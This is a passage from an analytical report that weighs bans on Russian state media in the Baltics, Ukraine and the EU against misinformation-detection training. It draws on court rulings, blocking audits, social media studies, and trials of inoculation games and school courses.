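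The bans can't explain all of this resentment. Latvia also removed Soviet monuments, switched minority schools to teaching only in Latvian, and required about 25,000 Russian citizens, many in their sixties and seventies, to prove they knew basic Latvian or risk expulsion. The survey question about Latvians' attitudes did not mention television.

Governments reply that they are defending themselves against a hostile state. Latvia held off on a full ban for years because it feared violating free speech, and Lithuania's early suspensions followed programmes that its regulator judged had incited war or hatred. Klesment adds that Estonia has not silenced Russian state journalists, who can still make their programmes but cannot distribute them on Estonian networks. This is a fair answer about the broadcasters' right to speak, but not about the viewers' right to receive information, which Western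 governments cited when they objected to Soviet jamming.

Ivars Āboliņš, who chairs Latvia's media regulator, also defended the end of public broadcasting in Russian. He called the day of the court's ruling historic and said Latvia was removing the consequences of the occupation from its public media (BB.LV's *This is a historic day for Latvia!* (2026)). In a separate dispute over commercial radio, he argued that because Latvia now funds schooling only in Latvian, it has no reason to fund a Russian-language information space (Euromaidan Press' *Latvia's Russian-language radio survives on a hidden state subsidy*).

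His argument is stronger as language policy than as defence against propaganda. A shared language could eventually give everyone the same news, but 28% of non-Latvians know little or no Latvian, and they need information now. The security reasons for banning a Russian state channel do not justify closing a Latvian channel that contradicts it.

### The three mixtures compared

Lithuania had the easiest task because few of its people relied on Russian television as their main source of information. Its results are therefore weak evidence of what its channel suspensions or volunteer "elves" would have achieved in Riga.

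Estonia and Latvia are a better comparison, since both have large Russian-speaking minorities. Estonia combined its bans with a Russian-language public channel and subsidies for private media, while Latvia banned some of the main channels earlier and put less effort into replacing them. Surveys put the remaining audience at 14% in both countries, but they were two years apart and asked different questions. Latvia's counted anyone who used banned media, while Estonia's counted only people who considered Russian outlets an important source, so actual use in Estonia may have been higher.

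The clearer difference is that Estonia's ETV+ gained viewers after the bans, whereas Latvian outlets as a whole did not. This suggests that bans work better when viewers have a credible alternative in their own language, although ETV+'s gain was small and many Russian speakers went to social media instead. Neither country's figures can show what the lessons contributed, because Estonia's compulsory course had barely begun in Russian-language schools.

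From January 2027 the two countries' policies will differ much more, because Estonia will still broadcast in Russian while Latvia will do so only in exceptional circumstances. Researchers at Riga Stradiņš University have just completed a two-year study comparing how people in both countries regard the media, according to the language they speak at home (BB.LV's *Why (Not) Trust the Media in Latvia?* (2026)). Repeating it in a few years would show whether Latvia's Russian speakers had come to trust Latvian-language news, or had turned away from it more than Estonia's Russian speakers had from Estonian-language news.

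## Blocking Russian media in Ukraine and the European Union

Surveys in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania could not separate the effect of the national bans from that of the war, because no similar audience kept access to Russian media. Researchers found better comparisons for the bans in Ukraine and the wider European Union, which are therefore the best-measured modern cases of blocking.

### Russian television and Ukrainian votes in 2014

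In 2014 only some Ukrainians could receive analogue television signals from Russia. Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018), in *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, used this difference to estimate how the broadcasts affected voting, much as Wang did with Father Coughlin's radio signal. They compared reception with detailed local results from that year's presidential and parliamentary elections, and also ran a survey. Russian television substantially increased the average vote for pro-Russian parties and candidates. Peisakhin and Rozenas attribute the increase to persuasion rather than to higher turnout among existing supporters.

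The broadcasts had the strongest effect on viewers who already favoured Russia, and a weaker or even reversed effect on those who were strongly pro-Western. Peisakhin and Rozenas' *When does Russian propaganda work — and when does it backfire* concludes that the broadcasts pushed the two sides further apart.

A block should therefore do the most good among viewers who lean towards Russia, but they also have the most reason to look for another way to watch.

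### Ukraine's ban on VKontakte

Ukraine tested whether such people would look elsewhere when it blocked VKontakte, a Russian social network similar to Facebook, in May 2017. VKontakte was then the country's second most visited social media platform, after YouTube, according to the University of Copenhagen (2022). The government called the ban a matter of national security because the Kremlin controlled Russian social media. (Ukraine was also training citizens through a course called Learn to Discern, which the next section covers.)

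Golovchenko (2022), in *Fighting Propaganda with Censorship*, treated the sudden ban as a natural experiment and compared users with strong and weak political and social ties to Russia. Activity fell even though the vast majority of users could have legally bypassed the ban. Those with strong ties to Russia were at least as likely to be affected as the others. Golovchenko concludes that people responded mainly to the inconvenience of getting around the ban, not to their opinion of the state that imposed it.

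The Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine Blocks Russian Social Networks* reports that Russian websites lost about half of their usual Ukrainian traffic in the first weeks of the ban, while the number of Facebook users in Ukraine rose by 35%. Many people also turned to Opera, a browser with a built-in VPN. The following year, Ukrainian analysts working for NATO StratCom examined more than 300,000 profiles and found that the number of active users had fallen to about a third. Euromaidan Press' *Two important results of Ukraine's ban of VKontakte Russian social network* (2019) reports that those who remained had become more closely connected, more radical and more hostile to Ukraine.

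That last finding is hard to reconcile with Golovchenko's. If pro-Russian users left at the same rate as everyone else, the remaining group should not have become more pro-Russian simply because moderates had gone. A small core with extreme views may have stayed, since people with friends in Russia are not necessarily radicals. Or those who stayed may have become more extreme once they mostly heard from each other, in which case the ban did them some harm.

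Ukrainians who left VKontakte could switch to Facebook. RT's regular audience had no equally close substitute, so they may have had more reason to evade a ban.

### The European ban and who enforces it

On 1 March 2022, five days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council of the EU, which represents member governments, banned two state-controlled Russian news outlets, RT (formerly Russia Today) and Sputnik. The regulation forbids "operators" to broadcast the outlets' content or help anyone else do so, whether by cable, satellite, internet provider, video platform or app. It also suspends the outlets' licences, but their staff may still do research and interviews in the EU.

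The Council added three more outlets to the list in June 2022, as *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (2024) records. One was RTR Planeta, which Lithuania had taken off the air for three months in 2015. By August 2026 the list had grown to 27.

National governments are supposed to make internet providers block the banned outlets' websites. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest social media companies to restrict the same material. But the European Commission publishes the outlets' names without a full list of their web addresses, so each country or provider has to work out which addresses to block.

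In July 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on who counts as an "operator" under the EU's ban on broadcasting RT. German prosecutors had charged three people who posted RT videos on a free website funded by donations. The ban covers anyone responsible for making the content available, paid or unpaid, however little they post, according to the court's *The prohibition on broadcasting content from the channel Russia Today applies also* (2026). Global Sanctions' *European Court of Justice interprets 'operator' in Russia Reg 833 broadcast prohibition* (2026) reports that this departs from the European Commission's guidance.

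### The first weeks on Twitter

The best study of the ban's effects is Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent's *Censorship in Democracy* (2026). It follows 146,633 Twitter users who posted about the war in five EU countries (Austria, France, Germany, Ireland and Italy) and two outside the EU (Britain and Switzerland), where Twitter still showed RT and Sputnik. An AI model labelled each tweet as pro-Russian, neutral or anti-Russian.

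The researchers called users "connected" if they had interacted with the banned outlets or with someone who had. They then calculated:

effect = (change for connected EU users − change for other EU users) − (change for connected non-EU users − change for other non-EU users)

The first subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected everyone in the EU, such as the arrival of Ukrainian refugees, and the second removes the effect of anything that affected RT's circle everywhere, such as a change in Moscow's messaging. The first row below uses this method, while the other rows compare EU users with users outside the EU.

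| Measure | Change after the ban |
|---|---|
| Pro-Russian tweets by connected users | −21.7% |
| Pro-Russian tweets by all users | −13.6% |
| All tweets about the war | −6.7% |
| Direct citations of RT and Sputnik | About −68% |
| Pro-Russian tweets by the most regular pro-Russian posters | −14.5% |

Direct citations of the banned outlets fell most, but they came from a handful of users. Nearly all of the overall decline came from posts that never named the outlets. Caesmann and colleagues suggest that RT and Sputnik had supplied other people with topics and arguments. As evidence, they report that the share of EU users' tweets about the outlets' five main topics of the day fell by 17%. Some users may also have censored themselves because they expected stricter rules.

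The regular pro-Russian posters did not fill the gap, and their tweets attracted no more engagement than before. A fall in pro-Russian content on Twitter can also matter to people who don't use the site, because traditional news outlets often pick up stories from it (Cagé, Hervé and Mazoyer, cited by Caesmann and colleagues).

The 13.6% figure is less certain than the one for connected users, because European opinion was turning against Russia anyway. It also partly reflects people tweeting less about the war. All tweets fell by 6.7%, so the pro-Russian share of the conversation appears to have fallen by only about 7%. Part of the measured gap may also come from an increase in the comparison group, since mentions of RT and Sputnik rose by about a third outside the EU.

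The study covers only two weeks after the ban, because Britain imposed its own on 18 March. It measures what people posted, not what they read or believed.

### Fringe groups on Facebook

*Blocking the information war* (Santos Okholm, Ebrahimi Fard and ten Thij, 2024) studied 492 public Facebook groups in nine western and northern European countries that regularly shared far-right, anti-vaccine or conspiracy websites. Links to RT and Sputnik fell sharply after the EU blocked the two outlets and stayed low for three months. Links to other pro-Russian websites rose a little but remained marginal.

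The groups shared many links to the messaging service Telegram both before and after the ban. Among the 50 Telegram channels they shared most, the number of pro-Russian ones rose from 7 to 14. The groups appear to have replaced banned outlets with these channels, but the study had no comparison group outside the EU, and the war would have increased interest in channels about Ukraine even without a ban. The newly popular channels also made up for only a small part of the lost sharing.

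### What people could still reach in 2025 and 2026

For *Holding the line* (2025), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, tested 58 banned web addresses through the three largest internet providers in each of six countries. The providers blocked 247 of the 1,044 attempts, or 24%. Germany's providers each blocked between 25 and 33 addresses, and France's between 14 and 28. One Italian provider blocked more than two-thirds of the addresses, and the other two blocked none. Slovakia's providers blocked nothing, because the country's legal power to order blocks had expired in 2022.

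Even a working block is easy to avoid. To open a website, a browser looks up the site's numerical address in an online directory, and most European providers block a site by setting their own directory to withhold its address. Many phones and computers use a directory run by another company, sometimes without the owner knowing. When ISD sent five requests through one German provider, the provider's directory blocked three, but a Russian company's directory answered the other two.

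However, people do not necessarily visit the sites they can access. Most of the 58 sites had fewer than 1,000 monthly visitors from each of the six countries. Five had more than 50,000 monthly visitors from Germany, where blocking was most consistent, while none had more than 30,000 from Italy, where two of the three providers blocked nothing. RT publishes in German but had no Italian edition, so demand probably explains more of this difference than enforcement does.

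The blocks also affect sites that have nothing to do with Russia. Van der Sar, in *EU Ban on Russian War Propaganda Misfires*, found the Chinese social network Weibo and several pirate television services on a Dutch list of more than 700 blocking targets.

### Mirror sites and forged newspapers

RT also offers mirror sites, which are copies of its website at new addresses, such as "swentr" ("rtnews" spelled backwards). In February 2026 the German newsroom Correctiv found more than 20 mirrors of RT's German site that people could reach through the largest internet providers and find with an ordinary search, according to InternetUA's *Telegram та дзеркальні сайти* (2026). Telegram's blocks are also incomplete. The researcher Iryna Subota found at least one blocked channel for only 16 of the 27 banned outlets, and a single outlet may run dozens of channels.

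Other organisations can repeat the blocked outlets' material under their own names. The Alliance for Securing Democracy identified the Russian embassy and Chinese state media as the most notable of these proxies in France. AI chatbots also pass on the outlets' content, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026).

Mirror sites mostly serve people who are already looking for RT, but the Doppelgänger operation, which the Brussels research group EU DisinfoLab exposed in September 2022, targeted a wider audience. Its operators registered web addresses that closely resembled those of newspapers such as *Der Spiegel*, *Le Monde* and *The Guardian*. They copied the papers' design, added invented articles that opposed support for Ukraine, and spread the links through fake accounts and advertisements on Facebook. Readers who did not check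 the address would think the article came from a newspaper they trusted.

A ban on named outlets can't stop forged pages that use another outlet's name. The authorities have to find each address, and the operators can register another within hours. The EU imposed sanctions on two Russian companies behind the forgeries in July 2023, and the American government seized 32 of the operation's web addresses in September 2024. Meta was still failing to keep pro-Russian political messages off its platforms in June 2024, according to the algorithm specialist Paul Bouchaud in CNRS News' *Russian propaganda floods Europe's social networks* (2024).

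Doppelgänger began within months of the ban, which is consistent with Russia substituting forged newspapers for RT. But Russia was at war and had reasons to forge newspapers whether or not RT was on the air.

### How much of the first drop survives

No study has measured the same western European audience before the ban and again in 2025 or 2026, so any estimate of the change in the outlets' reach is rough. The 68% fall in direct citations on Twitter can serve as a proxy for the initial drop. The estimate also assumes that, before the ban, half of the outlets' audience came through their websites and half through television, apps and social media accounts, which the ban largely closed.

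Nine of the 18 providers in ISD's audit blocked RT's main site, and two of the five requests in its smaller test got through. At those rates, website blocking would cut off 0.50 × 0.60, or 30%, of the first half of the audience. If 40% of the second half went looking for the websites, as in the first section's worked example, and 70% of them got through, 28% of that half would regain access and 72% would remain cut off. The total loss would be 51% of the audience, three-quarters of the original drop. If mirrors made website blocking useless, the loss would be 30%, or 44% of the original drop.

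The longer-term evidence suggests that fewer than 40% of users seek out blocked media. VKontakte had lost about two-thirds of its active Ukrainian users by the year after its ban, and the share of Latvia's Russian speakers who used banned outlets had fallen by 80% about a year and a half after the invasion. So more than half of the initial drop in direct reach has probably lasted. Beetz, Lipinski and Maurer (2026) also judge in *Verbieten, sanktionieren, bestrafen* that the sanctions have made RT much less relevant in Europe, but they are legal scholars and do not measure its audience.

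Blocking Russian media may have less lasting benefit if the aim was to reduce all pro-Russian material. Such material fell by only 13.6% at first, and forged newspapers and unbranded Telegram channels have since added more.

### The free-expression objection

The EU ban blocks everything RT and Sputnik publish, including accurate reports, even for people who want to see it. Governments imposed it without giving the broadcasters a hearing, although France already had an independent regulator that could punish RT France for particular programmes.

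RT France asked the EU's General Court to annul the ban and lost in July 2022. Under the *Judgment of the General Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022), a limit on free expression must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the freedom intact, serve a recognised public interest, and be proportionate.

The court found a legal basis for the ban in the EU treaties. It held that the ban respected the essence of freedom of expression because it was temporary and reversible, and because RT France could still make programmes and sell them outside the EU. It also held that the ban's aims, protecting the EU's security and putting pressure on Russia to end the war, were in the public interest. The court accepted that the EU had not given RT France a hearing first because the outbreak of war required speed. It also thought that the EU could apply a ban more uniformly than national regulators could.

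To decide whether the ban was proportionate, the judges looked at who controlled RT France and what it had broadcast. The Russian state provided almost all of the budget of the channel's parent organisation, and RT's editor-in-chief had described the group as an "information arm" against the West in wartime. In the first four days of the invasion, guests on RT France repeatedly called the attack defensive, and presenters rarely challenged them.

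Ó Fathaigh and Voorhoof (2022), in *Case Law, EU*, seriously question this reasoning and call the judgment arguably a "deeply-problematic" application of the law. One weakness is that the evidence concerned what RT France said, not its effect on viewers. The court required only that the broadcasts be capable of threatening public order and that the ban be capable of protecting it. Peisakhin and Rozenas' results make the threat plausible, but they come from Ukraine, a divided country bordering Russia, where far more people watched Russian television than in the EU.

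The argument that the ban is temporary has also weakened, because the Council first set it to end on 31 July 2022 and has since extended it to 31 July 2027. The court said the ban could continue only while Russia kept up both the war and the propaganda, but that condition sets no final date.

Caesmann and colleagues tested whether the ban harmed public trust. In 2025 they surveyed 900 people in Germany, France and Italy and told a random half about the ban. That half rated the EU's commitment to free speech and independent media slightly lower (by 0.09 of a standard deviation), a difference that could be due to chance. The reaction came mostly from people who placed themselves in the political centre, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

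## Modern controlled trials of detection training

Researchers who study detection training can create their own comparison groups, whereas those who studied the bans on Russian media had to find them after governments had acted. Most modern trials tested a short list of tips, a course, or inoculation through a game or video.

### Short tips

In April 2017 Facebook put "Tips to Spot False News" at the top of users' news feeds in 14 countries. One tip told readers to be sceptical of headlines, because shocking claims that sound unbelievable probably are. *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* (Guess, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) tested versions of this list in the United States and India. The researchers showed the tips to randomly chosen participants, then asked all participants to rate the accuracy of published headlines.

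| | United States, online | India, online | India, mostly rural, face to face |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the first survey | 4,907 | 3,273 | 3,744 |
| Believed false headlines, without and with tips | 32% and 24% | 49% and 44% | 62%, no significant change |
| Believed mainstream headlines, without and with tips | 57% and 55% | 63% and 60% | 72%, no significant change |
| Immediate gain in discernment | 26.5% | About 17% | None |
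| Gain left a few weeks later | About a third | None | None |

In the United States, the tips cut belief in false headlines by about a quarter, the effect that the first section's worked example assumed for training. But about three weeks later, belief was 29% with the tips and 33% without them, a reduction of only about an eighth. With that smaller effect, the training in the example would prevent about 730 conversions instead of 1,500.

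Many people did not take in the tips. About two-thirds of the Americans who saw them could answer questions about them afterwards, but only 28% of the online Indian group could. The face-to-face group lived in one of India's poorest regions, and only 11% of them used WhatsApp, compared with 90% of the online group. Judging headlines was less familiar to them.

Some of the Americans had also let the survey company record which websites they visited. Guess and colleagues found no measurable change in their visits to false news, mainstream news or fact-checking sites.

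### Courses

The American non-profit IREX taught longer lessons in Ukraine before the country blocked VKontakte. Its course, Learn to Discern, ran from October 2015 to March 2016 with Canadian government money. IREX trained 361 people, who then taught more than 15,000 others in their workplaces and communities, typically for about half a day. Participants learned who owned Ukraine's media and practised spotting emotional manipulation in headlines, pictures and videos.

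IREX evaluated the course itself. *Winning the war on state-sponsored propaganda* (Murrock, Amulya and colleagues, 2018) compared 207 participants with 205 similar people who had not taken the course. A year and a half after the course, participants scored 13% higher at analysing a false story about school reform and 28% higher on knowledge of the news industry. They scored 6% higher on an accurate story about a shooting at the border, but that difference could have been due to chance.

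The result is valuable because the delay is unusually long. However, the course was not randomly assigned, and people who accept a colleague's invitation to a workshop on propaganda may already be better at judging news. Matching the groups by age, sex, region and education can't remove that difference. Murrock and colleagues also call participants "13% more likely" to identify a fake story, but the figure compares average scores on a single story.

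American researchers have tested a more specific skill. Professional fact-checkers spend little time studying an unfamiliar website and instead open new browser tabs to find out what other sources say about it, a method called lateral reading. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in which researchers trained high-school teachers in one urban district to teach this method in six one-hour lessons over three months. The 271 pupils who had the lessons improved significantly more at judging online sources than 228 pupils in matched classes. Here too, the classes were matched rather than randomly assigned.

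*Lateral reading* (2021) describes a similar attempt in an online college course. Students checked other sources more often afterwards, but the study had no untrained group for comparison.

A pupil who reads laterally may discover that a strange-looking site is reliable, so the method can help people confirm true reports as well as reject false ones. But it takes more time than most people spend on a headline, and a test at school can't show whether pupils use it at home.

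### Two trials in Bihar

The most informative contrast is between two trials in the Indian state of Bihar. *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* (Badrinathan, 2021) reports a trial run by the political scientist Sumitra Badrinathan that largely failed. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) reports a later trial, which she helped to run, that succeeded.

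| | Home visits, 2019 | Classroom course, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,224 adults in the city of Gaya, all with their own phone and WhatsApp | 13,592 pupils aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages, few with their own phone |
| Lesson | One visit of up to an hour | Four 90-minute classes over 14 weeks, with homework |
| Who taught it | Survey workers | Specially trained teachers, on a course that a state agency offered |
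| Subject | Political rumours | Health myths |
| Comparison group | A talk about plastic pollution | Classes in English conversation |
| First test | 12 false and 2 true stories, about two weeks later | 4 false and 4 true stories, in the weeks after the last class |
| Result | No significant average effect | Discernment up by 0.32 standard deviations |

In 2019 survey workers visited people, showed them how to trace the origin of a picture and use a fact-checking website, and corrected four false stories. People understood the lesson, since fewer than 5% still believed the corrected stories they were asked about at the end of the visit. But two weeks later they were no better than the comparison group at spotting other false stories.

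The training's effect differed by party, which the average does not show. Supporters of the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) became worse at identifying false stories that favoured their party, while everyone else became better at it. Badrinathan suggests that BJP supporters were defending their party, since the visits took place during a general election. Party workers were also knocking on doors several times a day, so one more visit may have had little effect.

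The test left little room for improvement because people rejected, on average, 9.9 of the 12 false stories. Fewer than one in ten believed half of them. In the classroom trial, by contrast, 55% of untrained pupils believed that exorcism could cure a snake bite.

The classroom course taught pupils about bias, reliable sources and ways to check a claim. In the last session they role-played talking to a parent who repeats a health myth at dinner, a difficult conversation where children are expected to defer to their elders. Only two of the eight stories in the first test had come up in class, and the result held when those two were excluded.

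About four months after the course, researchers telephoned 2,059 of the pupils. Trained pupils were still more discerning about health stories, by 0.26 standard deviations. They were also better at judging political stories from the 2024 general election, by 0.31, although the classes had avoided politics. Their parents did better on health stories too, by 0.27, perhaps because pupils brought home handouts and assignments.

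Amar and colleagues plausibly attribute much of the success to repeated lessons over several months, but the two trials also differed in the participants' age, the teachers, the subject and the difficulty of the test. Only pupils who attended at least two sessions showed a gain, which seems to support the explanation, though it could also be because keener pupils attend more classes. The subject alone can't explain the trials' different results, because the pupils' skills carried over to politics. Still, learning about health first may have let them practise without having to defend a party.

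Another weakness of the classroom result is that the researchers recruited the two groups' teachers separately, so part of the gain could have come from better teachers rather than the curriculum. The comparison is otherwise strong, because both groups had signed up for a free course without knowing its subject.

### How inoculation games and videos work

In McGuire's 1961 experiments, refuting an argument protected people mainly against that same argument. Modern inoculation is meant to avoid this limit by teaching people the techniques that many false messages share.

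*Bad News*, a free online game released in 2018, casts the player as someone who spreads disinformation. Players choose which posts to publish and try to gain followers without losing credibility. Over about 15 minutes they earn six badges, for impersonating others, provoking emotion, dividing people, inventing conspiracies, discrediting critics and trolling. The comic examples serve as the weakened attack, and the player learns how each trick works by using it.

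In *Fake news game confers psychological resistance against online misinformation*, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019) had about 15,000 people rate sample posts before and after playing the game *Bad News*. Players judged misleading posts less reliable afterwards, but the study had no comparison group. In *Good News about Bad News*, Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020) randomly assigned 198 people to play either *Bad News* or Tetris. Immediately afterwards, the *Bad News* players rated misleading posts about 0.6 standard deviations less reliable than the Tetris players did.

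Prebunking videos need less effort from the audience. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues tested five cartoons, each about 90 seconds long. Each cartoon warns viewers that someone may try to manipulate them, explains one technique and gives a harmless example. The video on false dichotomies, which present only two choices when there are more, uses a scene from *Star Wars* in which a character insists that anyone not with him is his enemy. The other videos cover emotional language, incoherent arguments, scapegoating and personal attacks.

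In six online experiments with about 6,500 people, viewers of these cartoons became better at recognising the techniques than people who watched an unrelated video. They also got better at telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones.

The researchers then worked with Google to show two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. Almost a million Americans watched for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, YouTube showed some of them a single question about which technique a made-up headline used. It showed the same question to people who had not seen the video. Among the 22,632 people who responded, viewers answered correctly about five percentage points more often.

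This was a rare test outside a survey, conducted on people who had come to watch something else. But the question used manipulative headlines, so it could not show whether viewers had also become suspicious of neutral ones.

### Decay and boosters

Few trials test participants again after more than a few weeks. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation*, found that the effect of *Bad News* lasted about three months among people who took follow-up tests roughly one, five and thirteen weeks after playing. Among people who took no tests in between, the effect had mostly disappeared after two months. Repeated testing apparently served as extra practice, so studies that test the same people several times may overstate how long the effect lasts.

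*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments on 11,759 people. The effects of written messages and videos could last a month, but those of games seemed to fade faster. The researchers compared two explanations for the fading, that people forget the lesson or that the threat stops worrying them and they lose the motivation to resist. How well people remembered the lesson predicted lasting protection much better than their motivation did, and short boosters that refreshed their memory restored some of the effect.

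A single lesson months before an election would therefore need a reminder close to the vote. A platform can easily show a short video again, but repeating a workshop is harder. The pupils in Bihar kept most of their gain for four months without an organised booster, though each class in their course had repeated earlier material.

### The dispute over general distrust

People may believe fewer false stories because their judgement has improved or because they have become suspicious of everything, as with course B in the first section. People normally assume that what others tell them is true. *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience* explains that, in experiments, making people suspicious of a speaker helps them catch lies but also leads them to reject more true statements.

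Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) argued that this had happened with inoculation games. In *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news*, they reanalysed five earlier studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, a similar game about Covid-19. They used a method from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two kinds of item apart from a general tendency to answer "false". The score can be written as:

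A = P(T > F) + ½ × P(T = F)

T is a person's rating of a randomly chosen true item, and F is their rating of a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means the person rated every true item above every false one. If a game makes someone lower every rating by one point, the ranking and the score stay the same.

When the true and false items were comparable, the games did not improve this score. Players became more inclined to call any item false.

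If a test mixes plausible myths with obvious facts, people could appear more discerning when they have only become more suspicious. Someone who becomes warier may start to doubt a plausible myth but will still accept that smoking causes lung cancer. Greater suspicion could therefore explain part of the first result in Bihar, where nearly all pupils already believed the true health statements.

Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, ran experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Media literacy tips, fact-checks and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in false claims, but they also made people more sceptical of true ones. An American study, *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism of Both Inaccurate and Accurate Cancer News*, reported much the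 same effect.

Even a small loss of belief in true news can matter, because people see so much more of it. In the American trial by Guess and colleagues, the tips reduced belief in false headlines by about 7 percentage points and in mainstream ones by about 2. If p is the share of false items in what a person reads, the tips correct more judgements than they spoil only if:

7p > 2(1 − p)

This requires more than about 22% of news to be false, which is a lot. But the tips did not affect all true news equally, as the calculation assumes. They mostly added doubt about less familiar outlets, while Americans mostly read well-known ones. Using records of what people read, Guess and colleagues estimated that the tips would raise the share of stories people judged correctly from 62.9% to 64.6%, a much smaller benefit than the 26.5% gain in discernment suggests.

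Amar and colleagues offer a different defence of the slight rise in their pupils' scepticism about true health stories. They argue that it is reasonable in India, where leading news channels have broadcast unverified and doctored footage. The extra doubt was no longer detectable four months later, but the pupils' greater resistance to false stories remained, which is hard to explain by general suspicion alone.

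Inoculation researchers have replied with new data. In *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation for gamified inoculation interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) added a round to *Bad News* in which players judge posts and learn whether they were right. This improved players' ability to tell true posts from false ones. The added round corrects players who call everything false, which the original game did not do.

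*A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) then covered 33 experiments with about 37,000 people. On average, inoculation improved discrimination without making people more inclined to reject everything. These experiments support a general conclusion better than the five studies of games that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed. Two of the paper's authors, Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden, are leading advocates of inoculation, though that does not make the analysis wrong.

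The meta-analysis does not settle which kinds of item people should be able to tell apart. Many inoculation studies test whether people can tell invented manipulative posts from invented neutral ones. *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, 2024) instead used headlines based on real true and false news and varied how emotional the wording was. In five studies with 7,286 people, the video on emotional language helped viewers notice emotional manipulation, but it helped them tell truth from falsehood only when combined with a prompt to think about accuracy.

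Recognising manipulation may be more useful against propaganda than spotting false claims, because a campaign can rely on facts. But, as with the seven propaganda devices, someone who notices a technique still has to decide whether the claim is sound.

### How large the average effect is

*Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* (Huang, Jia and Yu, 2024), a broader meta-analysis of 49 experiments involving 81,155 people, found an average improvement of 0.60 standard deviations. Programmes with several sessions did better than single lessons, which fits the contrast between the two Bihar trials.

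That average probably overstates what a national programme would achieve. The classroom course in Bihar was much longer than most interventions and had about half the effect. The American tips reduced belief in false headlines by 0.20 standard deviations. The average also combines different outcomes, including intentions to share, which are easy to change in a survey.

Unsuccessful trials may also remain unpublished, a risk that the American Psychological Association's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* raises about literacy programmes. It reports short-term gains from teaching adolescents to judge health claims, but much less evidence outside schools. One review of community health literacy programmes began with 1,117 articles and found only seven studies that met its standards.

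### Sharing, voting and real campaigns

In most trials, participants rate headlines soon after a lesson on how to do so. Trained participants know what the researchers are looking for and give each headline more attention than they would while scrolling on a phone.

Trials that measure sharing usually rely on what people say they would share. In Bihar, the course improved pupils' stated choices about which stories to pass on by 0.21 standard deviations. But it had no overall effect on two measures closer to behaviour. One was whether pupils entering a lottery preferred to win a newspaper subscription or an entertainment magazine. The other was whether they would volunteer as "truth ambassadors" who correct rumours in a crisis. Boys became more willing to act but girls did not, perhaps because village custom makes it harder for girls to take a public role.

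A trial by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, more closely resembled a real campaign. It tested how American social media users reacted to Russian propaganda from the 2016 election, and whether short media literacy messages changed those reactions. IREX (2020) reports that the messages reduced engagement with the material. IREX had developed the messages from Learn to Discern and worked with RAND on the study, so it had an interest in the result. Whether people "like" a post in an experiment is also weak evidence of whether they would change their vote.

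None of these trials shows that trained people vote differently after a propaganda campaign. Wang estimated how many votes Roosevelt lost because of Father Coughlin's broadcasts, and Peisakhin and Rozenas estimated how Russian television changed votes in Ukraine. The comparable figure for training would be how many fewer votes such broadcasts change among people who have taken a course. Researchers could estimate this by randomly choosing which towns receive a course before an election, then checking whether propaganda changes fewer votes in those towns than in the others. That would require hundreds of towns and a campaign that reached them all, which helps to explain why researchers test people on headlines instead.

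Headline tests also leave out repetition and social pressure. A person may recognise a false story the first time but accept it after hearing it from friends for months. Ratings of fixed headlines do not show how people would respond to an AI system that adapts its arguments to their objections.

### Reach, cost and volunteers

Short lessons are cheap enough to reach millions. The YouTube campaign cost as little as five cents a view. At that price, if about one more viewer in twenty recognises a technique the next day, each additional person who recognises it costs roughly a dollar. The videos would have to run again to maintain the effect.

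Amar and colleagues put the full cost of the Bihar course at $4.84 per pupil, or less than a dollar if existing teachers taught it and one-time costs were excluded. At $4.84 each, training the 60,000 people in the first section's worked example would cost about $290,000. If the training cut their susceptibility by a quarter, each conversion prevented would cost about $190. This estimate assumes low wages and a one-quarter reduction in susceptibility, which may not hold elsewhere, and the trial did not measure susceptibility to a campaign.

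The cheaper version also drops some features that may have made the course work. The researchers hired outside teachers because those in Bihar's public schools were overworked and often absent. They used well-equipped libraries, sent staff to remind families about classes and promised a government certificate. Even so, only about half of the pupils attended all four sessions. According to Schoenberger, a follow-up study in Brazilian public schools is meant to compare two ways of teaching the subject. The comparison should help show which features matter.

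Learn to Discern taught more than 15,000 people directly, or fewer than one Ukrainian in 2,000. IREX estimates that participants passed on what they had learned to another 90,000, and that its advertisements about fake news reached 2.5 million. The evaluation tested only people who took the course, so its results don't apply to these larger audiences.

People who choose training may need it least. The older Americans in *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience* had signed up for a free online course. Before it began, they judged 64% of headlines correctly, compared with 55% in the untrained group. Afterwards they scored 85%, while the untrained group hardly changed. The course seems to have worked well for those who took it, but this is little evidence of how it would work for people who would never enrol. In the American tips trial, the people who took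 in the advice were more likely to be graduates and interested in politics.

Compulsory school lessons avoid much of this problem, but they miss adults. *Citizens Versus the Internet*, a review of tools for judging online information, calls formal education slow and unlikely to engage older people. The children in Bihar passed some of what they learned on to their parents, so a school course could reach some adults at no extra cost.

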